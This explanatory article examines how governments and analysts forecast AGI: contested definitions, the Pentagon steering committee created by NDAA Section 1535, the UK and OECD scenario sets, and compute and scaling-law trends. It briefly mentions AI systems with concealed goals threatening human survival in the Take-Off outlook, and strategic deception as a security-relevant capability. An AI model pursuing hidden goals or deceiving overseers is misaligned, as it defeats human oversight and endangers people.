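# Forecasting the path to artificial general intelligence: how governments and analysts project AI models, agents, hardware and infrastructure over short, medium and long horizons

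## What is AGI, and who has been told to forecast it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would perform at human level or above on most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which does only one kind of work, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. The leading AI models no longer fit the narrow category, since a single model can write software, translate a contract and work through a physics problem. Whether they are close to AGI depends a good deal on the definition, and people who use the term have never agreed on one.

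Governments have begun to ask when AGI might arrive and what would bring it about. The clearest case is the United States, where in December 2025 Congress ordered a committee of senior Pentagon officials to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of the technologies that could lead to AGI, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for a report. Such an analysis requires projecting software, chips, electricity supply and research ideas several years ahead, and there is no settled method for doing so.

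### Models, agents and compute

A modern AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a language model largely by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and adjusting the parameters slightly after each error. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a law or forecast about "frontier models" covers different models from one year to the next.

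An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human help. It often uses the same model that answers questions in a chat window, but it has tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, and runs in a loop, acting, reading the result and choosing its next step.

Compute is the amount of calculation a model uses. Training compute goes into making the model, mostly in one long run, while inference compute goes into using it and grows with the number of users and questions. As a rule of thumb for standard designs, engineers estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes about 2 per parameter for each token the finished model handles. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes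 about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training run equals about 30 billion answers. But an agent may use a million tokens on a single job, and 30 million such jobs would match the training run. The spread of agents therefore matters when forecasting how many chips and power stations AI will need.

### Forecasts, scenarios and extrapolations

In the strict sense, a forecast gives a probability or a date and can be scored later, though people also use the word loosely for any statement about the future. "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI agent will do a month of a software engineer's work unaided" is a forecast in the strict sense if the forecaster also says how to judge the work. Checking the 30 per cent takes many forecasts made at that probability, because a single outcome cannot show that it was wrong. Out of a hundred such forecasts, about thirty should come true.

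A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. An official might describe a 2030 in which progress has stalled and a handful of companies own all the capable models, then ask whether current policy would still work then. Such a scenario is not meant as a prediction, and nobody can score it for accuracy. The UK government and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have both published sets of AI scenarios.

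An extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. If a quantity has doubled every year for five years, extrapolation makes it eight times larger three years from now. The hard part is justifying the assumption that the trend will hold. Forecasters often start with an extrapolation and turn it into a forecast by estimating the probability that the trend will continue. Readers can mistake the date in a scenario for its author's best guess, or a line on a graph for a probability.

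A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks. For AI, a short horizon runs to about three years, a medium one to about 2035 and a long one beyond that. Measured trends are good evidence for short-horizon forecasts, but there is little to measure for long-horizon ones, which depend mostly on judgement about which ideas and bottlenecks will matter.

### Competing definitions of AGI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company staff in the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants broadly agreed that confusion over the term AGI makes it harder for policymakers to assess and respond to risks. OpenAI's mission statement uses AGI to mean systems "generally smarter than humans", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term".

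Three definitions show how widely the standard for AGI can vary. *S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This standard is fairly low, because a system can fall short on many tasks and still qualify, and it needs only the potential to match humans on the rest, even if it has not yet done so.

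*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold for AGI with five levels, based on how well a system performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" AGI equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, so AGI already existed by the lowest standard, but it found no system that had reached the competent level.

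The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June, sets a stricter standard. It requires AGI to "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including cyber offence, persuasion, research and self-improvement, as well as chemical, biological and nuclear applications. Few laboratories could safely test a system against experts in some of these domains.

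Suppose that in 2027 a company builds a system that matches the median professional at four desk tasks out of five, fails at the fifth, and does worse than a good specialist at every task. By Rounds's definition, AGI arrives in 2027. If the system's successors surpass the specialists at those four tasks in 2030, AGI arrives that year by Harrigan's definition, and Morris and colleagues would move the system from "competent" to "expert" at roughly the same time. If no system reaches human level at the fifth task until 2035, AGI arrives in 2035 for anyone who requires human-level performance at every task, as IBM does in a description that DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used to explain the term. Three analysts who agree on every technical fact could therefore publish dates up to eight years apart because they define AGI differently.

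Several speakers at the Capitol meeting wanted to replace the single threshold with specific capabilities that would matter to a government. One described AGI as general cognitive labour on demand, such as millions of programmers limited only by the supply of compute. Another meant a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, similarly describes AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking. These definitions suit forecasters better than comparisons with "human intelligence" because people can observe whether research has sped up or jobs have disappeared. They are still somewhat vague, since "greatly" and "most" need numbers. The Federation of American Scientists adds that speakers expected such capabilities to emerge piecemeal, in which case there may be no single date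 to forecast. Estimates at the meeting ranged from within this decade to ten or twenty years away, and some people thought the concept too incoherent for any date.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as far as the law permits. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order gives the new terms the same scope as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but in US government documents written since the order the term may refer to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts invoices. Readers of an official forecast of "Super Intelligence" therefore have to check which meaning it uses.

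### What Congress ordered in Section 1535

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence bill, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 contains the order to forecast and creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped to shape the text, traces the provision to one section in the Senate's version of the act and another in the House's.

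The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), lists thirteen posts. The committee has two co-chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the country's second-ranking military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other named members are the second-in-command of each military service and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office is now the Super Intelligence Office. The Secretary may add representatives of the military departments, of defence innovation centres and of other parts of the department. The named members have the authority to move money and change doctrine. None of their posts requires experience in forecasting,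 and Congress reserved no seat for an outside scientist or for the companies that build frontier models.

Subsection (d) gives the committee six duties. Most of them concern policy: how the Pentagon should evaluate and adopt systems more advanced than any that exist, how commanders keep the ability to override them, and how to defend against an adversary's AI. The forecasting duty is in (d)(2), where Congress listed the technologies to analyse:

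- current and emerging AI models, including frontier models and world models (learned models that predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions);
- "agentic algorithms", the methods behind agents;
- neuromorphic computing, meaning hardware modelled on nerve cells;
- applications of cognitive science to the design of AI;
- the infrastructure that AI systems will need for deployment at the scale "projected necessary for future capacity";
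- new designs or architectures in microelectronics;
- any other technology that the committee thinks appropriate.

Forecasters have far more evidence for some items than for others. Years of test scores and spending figures are available for frontier models, whereas a claim about what cognitive science will contribute is close to a guess about which research idea will work. The infrastructure item is about deployment, which suggests inference compute more than training compute. The list omits the use of AI to do AI research, which could change the pace of everything else on it, but the committee can consider that under the last item.

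Rounds's bill was an early draft of much of this. Both texts list nearly the same technologies, but changes to the surrounding wording alter the task.

| | S. 2604 (July 2025) | Section 1535 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| What to analyse | the "current trajectory" of technologies that "would support achievement of" AGI | the "forecasted trajectory", "across multiple time horizons", of technologies that "could enable" AGI |
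| Strategy | for adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | for the "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight" of advanced AI, including human override |
| Definition of AGI | match or exceed human intelligence on most cognitive tasks | none |
| Meetings | no set frequency | at least once every three months |
| Report and end date | 31 January 2027; 31 December 2027 | the same |

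A committee could satisfy the July wording by describing the current state of the technology and the direction it is heading. The December wording requires several forecasts over different time horizons. It also changes "would" to "could", so the committee need not assume that any of these technologies leads to AGI. The new question is better in principle but much harder to answer, and Congress removed the one definition that would have made it precise.

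Section 1535 defines two terms, "artificial intelligence" (by reference to an older defence act) and "innovation ecosystem". It does not define AGI or say how long the "multiple time horizons" are. These omissions are defensible, because a statutory definition of a changing technology may be out of date within a year or two, and the committee is free to write its own. But they also mean that almost any answer complies. The committee could choose horizons of one, two and three years or of five, fifteen and thirty, and could define AGI as a level that current models have already passed or one they may never reach. The text also does not require probabilities, so a set of scenarios might count as a "forecasted trajectory".

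The Deputy Secretary sends the report to the congressional defence committees. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part. Outsiders will be able to compare the official view with independent forecasts, except where the relevant material is in the annex. The committee's authority expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due, so no member will have a statutory duty to check whether any projections for 2030 or 2035 were accurate.

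### The committee's progress so far

Congress wanted the committee in place by 1 April 2026. A month earlier, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), about what he hoped it would study. Nearly all the questions in his letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), concern China, and several are forecasting questions more specific than those in the statute. He asked how well the United States can predict the capabilities of Chinese frontier models before their release, how large the gap is between the two countries in model performance and total training compute, and what information would narrow that estimate. He also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress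 feeds on itself and gives one side a lasting lead, and which physical signs, such as power use, cooling and the movement of chips, would reveal a secret data centre. He requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or held a first meeting. They do not treat this silence as proof of failure, since Congress never required the department to announce either step. Still, the lack of information is odd for a body with seven months left before its deadline. The same act created a separate team to assess the Pentagon's AI models, and for that team Congress required a briefing within 30 days of each major milestone. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a similar rule might have helped with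 the steering committee.

They worry more about the committee's capacity, because Section 1535 provides no dedicated staff or budget and the committee has to borrow both from existing offices. Its report is due ten months after the deadline for its creation, so with quarterly meetings it may meet only three or four times before reporting. Its members also have very full jobs already. Basumallik and colleagues therefore think the members will probably hand the work to subordinates with less authority, who will write something that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. But Basumallik and colleagues also point out that similar committees have pushed the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, and that a deadline set in law can win attention for a subject that would otherwise be neglected for daily business. They think the outcome depends on whether the chairs care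 and whether a few members of Congress keep asking about the work.

The worry about borrowed staff has some support from elsewhere in the department. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, cited findings by Congress's audit agency that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The parallel is loose because that office has a different job. Money is not scarce. Axios put the Pentagon's budget plan for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 at $13.4 billion, and a few full-time forecasters would cost a tiny fraction of that.

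By early December 2026 the committee had published no findings, with eight weeks left before its deadline. Meanwhile, some people in Washington had sought further AGI requirements in the next defence act. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from March, includes proposals to add an assessment of progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military and to make threats from AGI part of the AI chief's duties.

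Harrigan's amendment went much further than Section 1535 and seems to address some of its gaps. It would have set up a standing AGI Preparedness Initiative, required at least half of the initiative's technical staff to have graduate-level training or equivalent experience, and required a yearly report to Congress. The department would also have had to write its own tiered definitions of AGI, much as Morris and colleagues did, and tie them to capabilities that matter for security, such as model autonomy, strategic deception and the ability to produce stronger AI. Officials would have used those tiers to decide what intelligence to collect and what to buy. Harrigan wanted all this in Title II of the act, which covers research and development, but Title II has no section on AGI in the 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act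 for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

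## How do governments draw up scenarios for AI in 2030 and 2040?

If the Pentagon's committee answers Congress with scenarios, it can draw on British and OECD examples for AI in 2030. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) explains its method in enough detail to follow step by step. The office drew up the scenarios with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The office wants all departments to start planning from the same five scenarios.

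### From uncertainties to storylines

The Government Office for Science first used the method in 2023, in a hurry, to prepare for an international AI safety summit that November. It consulted more than 70 experts and published the results in April 2025 in *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The office began by listing "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly affect AI's future and that nobody can yet predict well. It settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one, it drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030.

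Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵, or 32, possible worlds. Many of these make no sense, and the analysts removed them with morphological analysis, a technique for testing how the values of several variables fit together. They tested each outcome against every other, which makes 40 comparisons, because the five axes form 10 pairs and each pair has four combinations of ends. Ruling out one combination removes 8 of the 32 worlds, because the other three axes can still take either value. In the 2026 edition's example, AI cannot displace many workers unless organisations adopt it widely, which would rule out worlds with mass redundancies and little use of AI.

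The experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the thirteen remaining scenarios, and the UK Government Office for Science wrote a narrative for each. Likelihood was not a criterion, so an improbable scenario could be chosen if planners would learn something from it, and the selection does not imply that the five are equally likely. The office also made the 2023 set deliberately pessimistic. It left out any scenario that was largely benign and assumed that the UK government would do nothing, so that departments could test policies on the problems that followed.

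The 2026 edition keeps the method but treats job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. This time the office mostly revised its earlier scenarios instead of selecting new ones from the 64 combinations possible with two extremes per uncertainty. Four of the five scenarios have direct predecessors, and the office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, for balance. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

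| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office thinks plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of early 2026. A high score is not always good, since a 5 for displacement means heavy job losses. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn, for example, has a 3 for distribution in its narrative but a 2 in an annex.

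Departments can no longer use the current set to plan for AI that becomes far better than human experts and stays under control. Take-Off is the only scenario with a 5 for capability, and it has a 1 for security. The 2023 set had a scenario with a 5 for capability and a 4 for safety, but the office has since merged it with a more dangerous one.

### What AI can do in 2030 on each trajectory

The Government Office for Science built the five narratives on three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Even so, it writes nearly all code and beats experts in "verifiable" fields such as software engineering, where a computer can check the answer. In those fields, it finishes jobs that would take an experienced person days. On other well-defined work, it matches a competent assistant. It remains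 poor at original insights, open-ended tasks and keeping skills it learns on the job, and people still occasionally have to step in. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, rapid progress continues. AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. People set the general direction, and AI works alone on projects that could take an experienced person a month or longer. It also does a large share of AI research, though with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short.

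In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. They learn continuously and can pursue a goal over any length of time. Automated AI research makes these systems possible, and scientific breakthroughs that would have taken decades take only years.

The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance "across most cognitive tasks". AGI in this sense exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. The office still advises policymakers not to fixate on the threshold, partly because AI could transform society before reaching it.

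Equally capable AI can lead to very different societies depending on the other five axes, so a finance ministry cannot work out which scenario to expect from a forecast of capability alone. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms use AI of the same ability to replace remote workers, only half of whom find new jobs, and much of the profit goes to companies overseas.

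### The outlook to 2040

Each narrative ends with a short, unscored outlook to 2040, and the office warns that outcomes become much more uncertain over this period. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s, although the reasons for keeping people involved may disappear in more and more occupations. In Slow Burn, AI's lasting economic effect could be as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040. In Take-Off, AI systems with concealed goals could also threaten human survival.

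By 2040 the three trajectories are hard to tell apart. After the slowdown in Slow Burn, developers may find a new design that brings sudden breakthroughs, which could surprise institutions accustomed to slow progress. In Open Frontier, transformative AI may also arrive during the 2030s. In Transformation Economy, fully automating AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. A slow start gives more time to prepare but does not rule out a later take-off. So far, the method has produced a few paragraphs of conditional statements per scenario for the long horizons that Congress asked about.

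### The OECD's scale of human abilities

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, took a narrower subject in a working paper for the OECD. They varied the capability of AI and treated adoption, jobs and geopolitics mainly as influences on it. They reviewed research published up to October 2025, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine technical experts, then described four classes of scenario, each with a historical parallel:

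- *Progress stalls.* AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. It can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it makes errors and needs detailed instructions and checking. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off in a similar way after 1960.
- *Progress slows.* AI is a useful assistant that handles well-defined tasks of hours or days but struggles to learn new skills. The parallel is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer once researchers had found the easy ones.
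- *Progress continues.* AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, under general direction. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.
- *Progress accelerates.* AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategy when circumstances change. DNA sequencing sped up like this when new techniques replaced old ones.

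Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each class of scenario. Progress could stall, for instance, because larger training runs bring smaller gains, but five years without a useful new algorithm would be unusual. Progress could accelerate because AI already helps improve its underlying algorithms, but a lack of compute for experiments could hold research back, and new ideas may become harder to find.

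They also score the scenarios on nine indicators of human ability that the OECD developed with AI researchers and psychologists. A score of 5 means roughly human level. The scenario in which progress stalls has the same scores as AI in late 2024.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030: slows | 2030: continues | 2030: accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
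| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and know what one does not know. Robotic intelligence means the ability to act independently in a natural environment.

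The main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Eight variants, two for each class, drop that assumption. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of continued progress, memory stays at 3, and social interaction and problem solving each fall by a point because both depend on remembering people and context. Scoring abilities separately is more informative than giving a single capability score, since employers and military commanders care which abilities are missing.

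The OECD divides accelerating progress into two variants, AGI and superintelligence. In the AGI variant, all nine indicators reach 5, including the two for robots. In the superintelligence variant, the seven non-physical indicators go beyond 5. The OECD's standard for AGI is stricter than that of the UK glossary, which would count a system as AGI if it matched people at every kind of thinking but handled objects clumsily.

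### The *International AI Safety Report 2026*

The OECD worked with the team behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's section on capabilities by 2030 reproduces the four classes, the paths that lead to them and the historical parallels. It notes that experts disagree on which class is most likely.

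In the report's own reading of the trends, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and could keep growing at that rate until about 2030, before shortages of chips, electricity or data stop it. The summary puts the resulting increase by 2030 at a factor of 125, but the main text puts it at about 3,000. Fivefold annual growth produces the lower figure after three years and the higher one after five.

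If current rates of progress hold, AI agents could complete software projects lasting several days with an 80 per cent success rate by 2030. That projection may prove too slow, since four months after it was published the Government Office for Science cited early signs that agents might soon manage tasks lasting weeks, though with a success rate of about 50 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about other fields, because most evidence on the new reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming. Use may also lag behind ability, as with medical systems that match human diagnosis in research but often need another three to five years before hospitals adopt them widely.

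### An independent set

Outside government, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). It listed 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

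Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The analysts looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. For example, they excluded an arms race without automated AI research because they thought AI would not become a big enough security priority without that automation. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types and asked 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry, to comment. The final set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each.

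The team omitted scenarios in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of risk, and the same is true of the British set.

The storylines in *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, run year by year, which makes them easier to check than the British narratives, most of which describe 2030 itself. In the web edition's Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026 as data and investment run short. Neither progress nor investment had stalled by then, so a planner can set that storyline aside or move its dates.

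Many of the same people worked on the official and independent scenarios. Bengio, who chaired the safety report, was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and another came from the AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the UK scenarios. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the think tank's project. The range that the two sets of scenarios share may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected teams had produced them.

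### Backcasting and stress-testing

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials start from a future that the government wants in 2030 and work backwards to the present. They list the steps needed to get there and separate those within their control from those they can only influence. In stress-testing, they test a proposed policy against all five scenarios to find where it fails. In the third exercise, they add a shock, such as the failure of an agreed safety check, and consider how it would disrupt the policy or push the world from one scenario towards another.

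Suppose a tax authority plans to have AI agents handle most of its correspondence by 2029 and to halve its staff. In Slow Burn, the agents still need people to step in, but too few staff remain. In Open Frontier, criminals attack the agents with cheap and capable AI. In Transformation Economy, the agents work well, but the authority depends on one of two American suppliers, and income tax revenue is falling because so many people have lost their jobs. In Take-Off, officials approve decisions they can barely follow. The authority might respond by keeping more of its experienced staff and making sure it can switch suppliers. Both changes help in several scenarios, so it can justify them without knowing which scenario is most likely.

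### Should scenarios have probabilities?

None of these sets of scenarios includes probabilities. The British office treated likelihoods as out of scope, Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty was too great, and the Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but wanted readers to take every scenario seriously.

The Government Office for Science bases its case against assigning probabilities to its scenarios on the difference between risk and deep uncertainty. An insurer deals with risk, because it knows what can happen to a house and has records of how often it does. Under deep uncertainty, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and the office argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve it. For advanced AI, there are also no earlier transitions to draw on. The British scenarios overlap too, since 2030 may combine parts of several, and probabilities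 for overlapping outcomes need not add up to 100 per cent. If probabilities were published, departments might also prepare only for the most likely scenario.

These are good reasons not to give a whole narrative a probability, but they are weaker for capability alone. The three trajectories would not overlap if the office set clear thresholds between them, and forecasters already estimate the chances of AI passing such thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20 per cent, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 per cent. These estimates are judgements and may be poor, but people can compare them and later check them against what happened.

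The office also judges likelihood without using numbers. Its analysts called some of the 32 worlds implausible, in effect giving them a probability near zero. They now think AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", and they expect capabilities to keep increasing in every scenario. New evidence since 2023 helped change their view, so data can reduce this uncertainty even if it cannot remove it. The OECD paper also implicitly weights its scenarios. When Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched slower or continued progress, although every expert thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

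Individual scenarios can fail, but a set running from a plateau to superintelligence is open to the objection that it cannot be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to discount any of their scenarios or variants, so almost any result in 2030 would fit one of them. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete software tasks of about four hours half the time, but the British office cites a measurement of 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still plateau, but at a higher level than that scenario describes. The other scenarios cover the faster outcome, so the set as a whole still holds.

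The lack of probabilities matters most when a policy is expensive and helps in only one scenario. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. On average, it pays for itself if Take-Off has more than a 10 per cent chance. The pilot study's figures of 8 and 20 per cent were for a different question, but the same figures for Take-Off would lead to opposite decisions. Probabilities would not settle that disagreement, but they would show officials what it was about. With scenarios alone, ministers can cite Take-Off to support the safeguard or Slow Burn to oppose it.

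In practice, users decide for themselves how much weight to give each scenario. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios for its own planning and assumed that AI would be highly capable. It reasoned that what mattered for health care was how the country would deploy and govern advanced AI, and whether it would capture the value. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which gave slow progress a weight of zero in its planning. It then extended the three remaining scenarios further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

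That choice makes sense for testing how the health system would cope under pressure, but it would be a risky basis for staffing, because the department would not have checked its plans against AI that still needs regular human help in 2030. Another department could just as reasonably drop Take-Off as too remote. The two would then plan for different futures from the same official scenarios, and the office's shared baseline would not reveal the disagreement.

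## What can the growth of compute and better algorithms say about the next few years?

The scenarios in which AI keeps improving until 2030 rest largely on two trends. Developers use more compute each year, and they keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount. To make a forecast, analysts extend both trends, estimate how well future models will predict text, and then judge what such models could do.

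### The scaling law

After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers test how well a language model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token the model gave a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69, one it gave 10 per cent scores 2.30, and one it gave 100 per cent scores 0. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average score over all the tokens in the test, so a lower loss means better prediction.

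A scaling law is an observed regularity that links this loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known version, which a team at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, a person might write "chocolate" or "jazz". The second term is the error from the model being too small to capture every pattern, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the error from training on too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. DeepMind estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

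A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have a loss of 1.690 + 0.074 + 0.094 = 1.858. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the compute and have a loss of 1.690 + 0.034 + 0.049 = 1.773. The loss above the 1.690 floor would roughly halve, from 0.168 to 0.083. Another hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve it again, so if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year.

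The formula is fitted to past experiments and may not hold for much larger models. Its constants also depend on the text. For example, computer code is more predictable than prose, so its floor is lower.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same loss as last year's method with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute.

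If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it will grow about 1,000-fold (4⁵) in five years. A widely used estimate from older language models is that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every eight months, which would cut it by a factor of about 180 (2^7.5) over the same period. Multiplying the two gives about 185,000 times as much effective compute. By DeepMind's formula, that would remove about five-sixths of the reducible error in the example above.

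This multiplication assumes the two trends are independent, but the gains from many algorithmic improvements depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If gains like this are common, some of the measured progress in algorithms came from the growth in compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas.

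The calculation also assumes that both rates stay constant, that developers can find enough text for the larger models, and that the extra compute goes into pretraining. The last assumption was reasonable in 2022, but developers have since moved a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns to repeat behaviour that scores well.

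### Updating the two rates

Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research group specialising in AI trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise gives a factor of about five. According to Epoch AI, extending this trend from 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024 fairly accurately.

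However, the best models no longer always come from the largest training runs. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵. Fourfold yearly growth from there would give about 2.6 × 10²⁷ by autumn 2026, more than 25 times the 10²⁶ McCandlish cited. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, though it would still need huge amounts of compute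 to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and produce training data.

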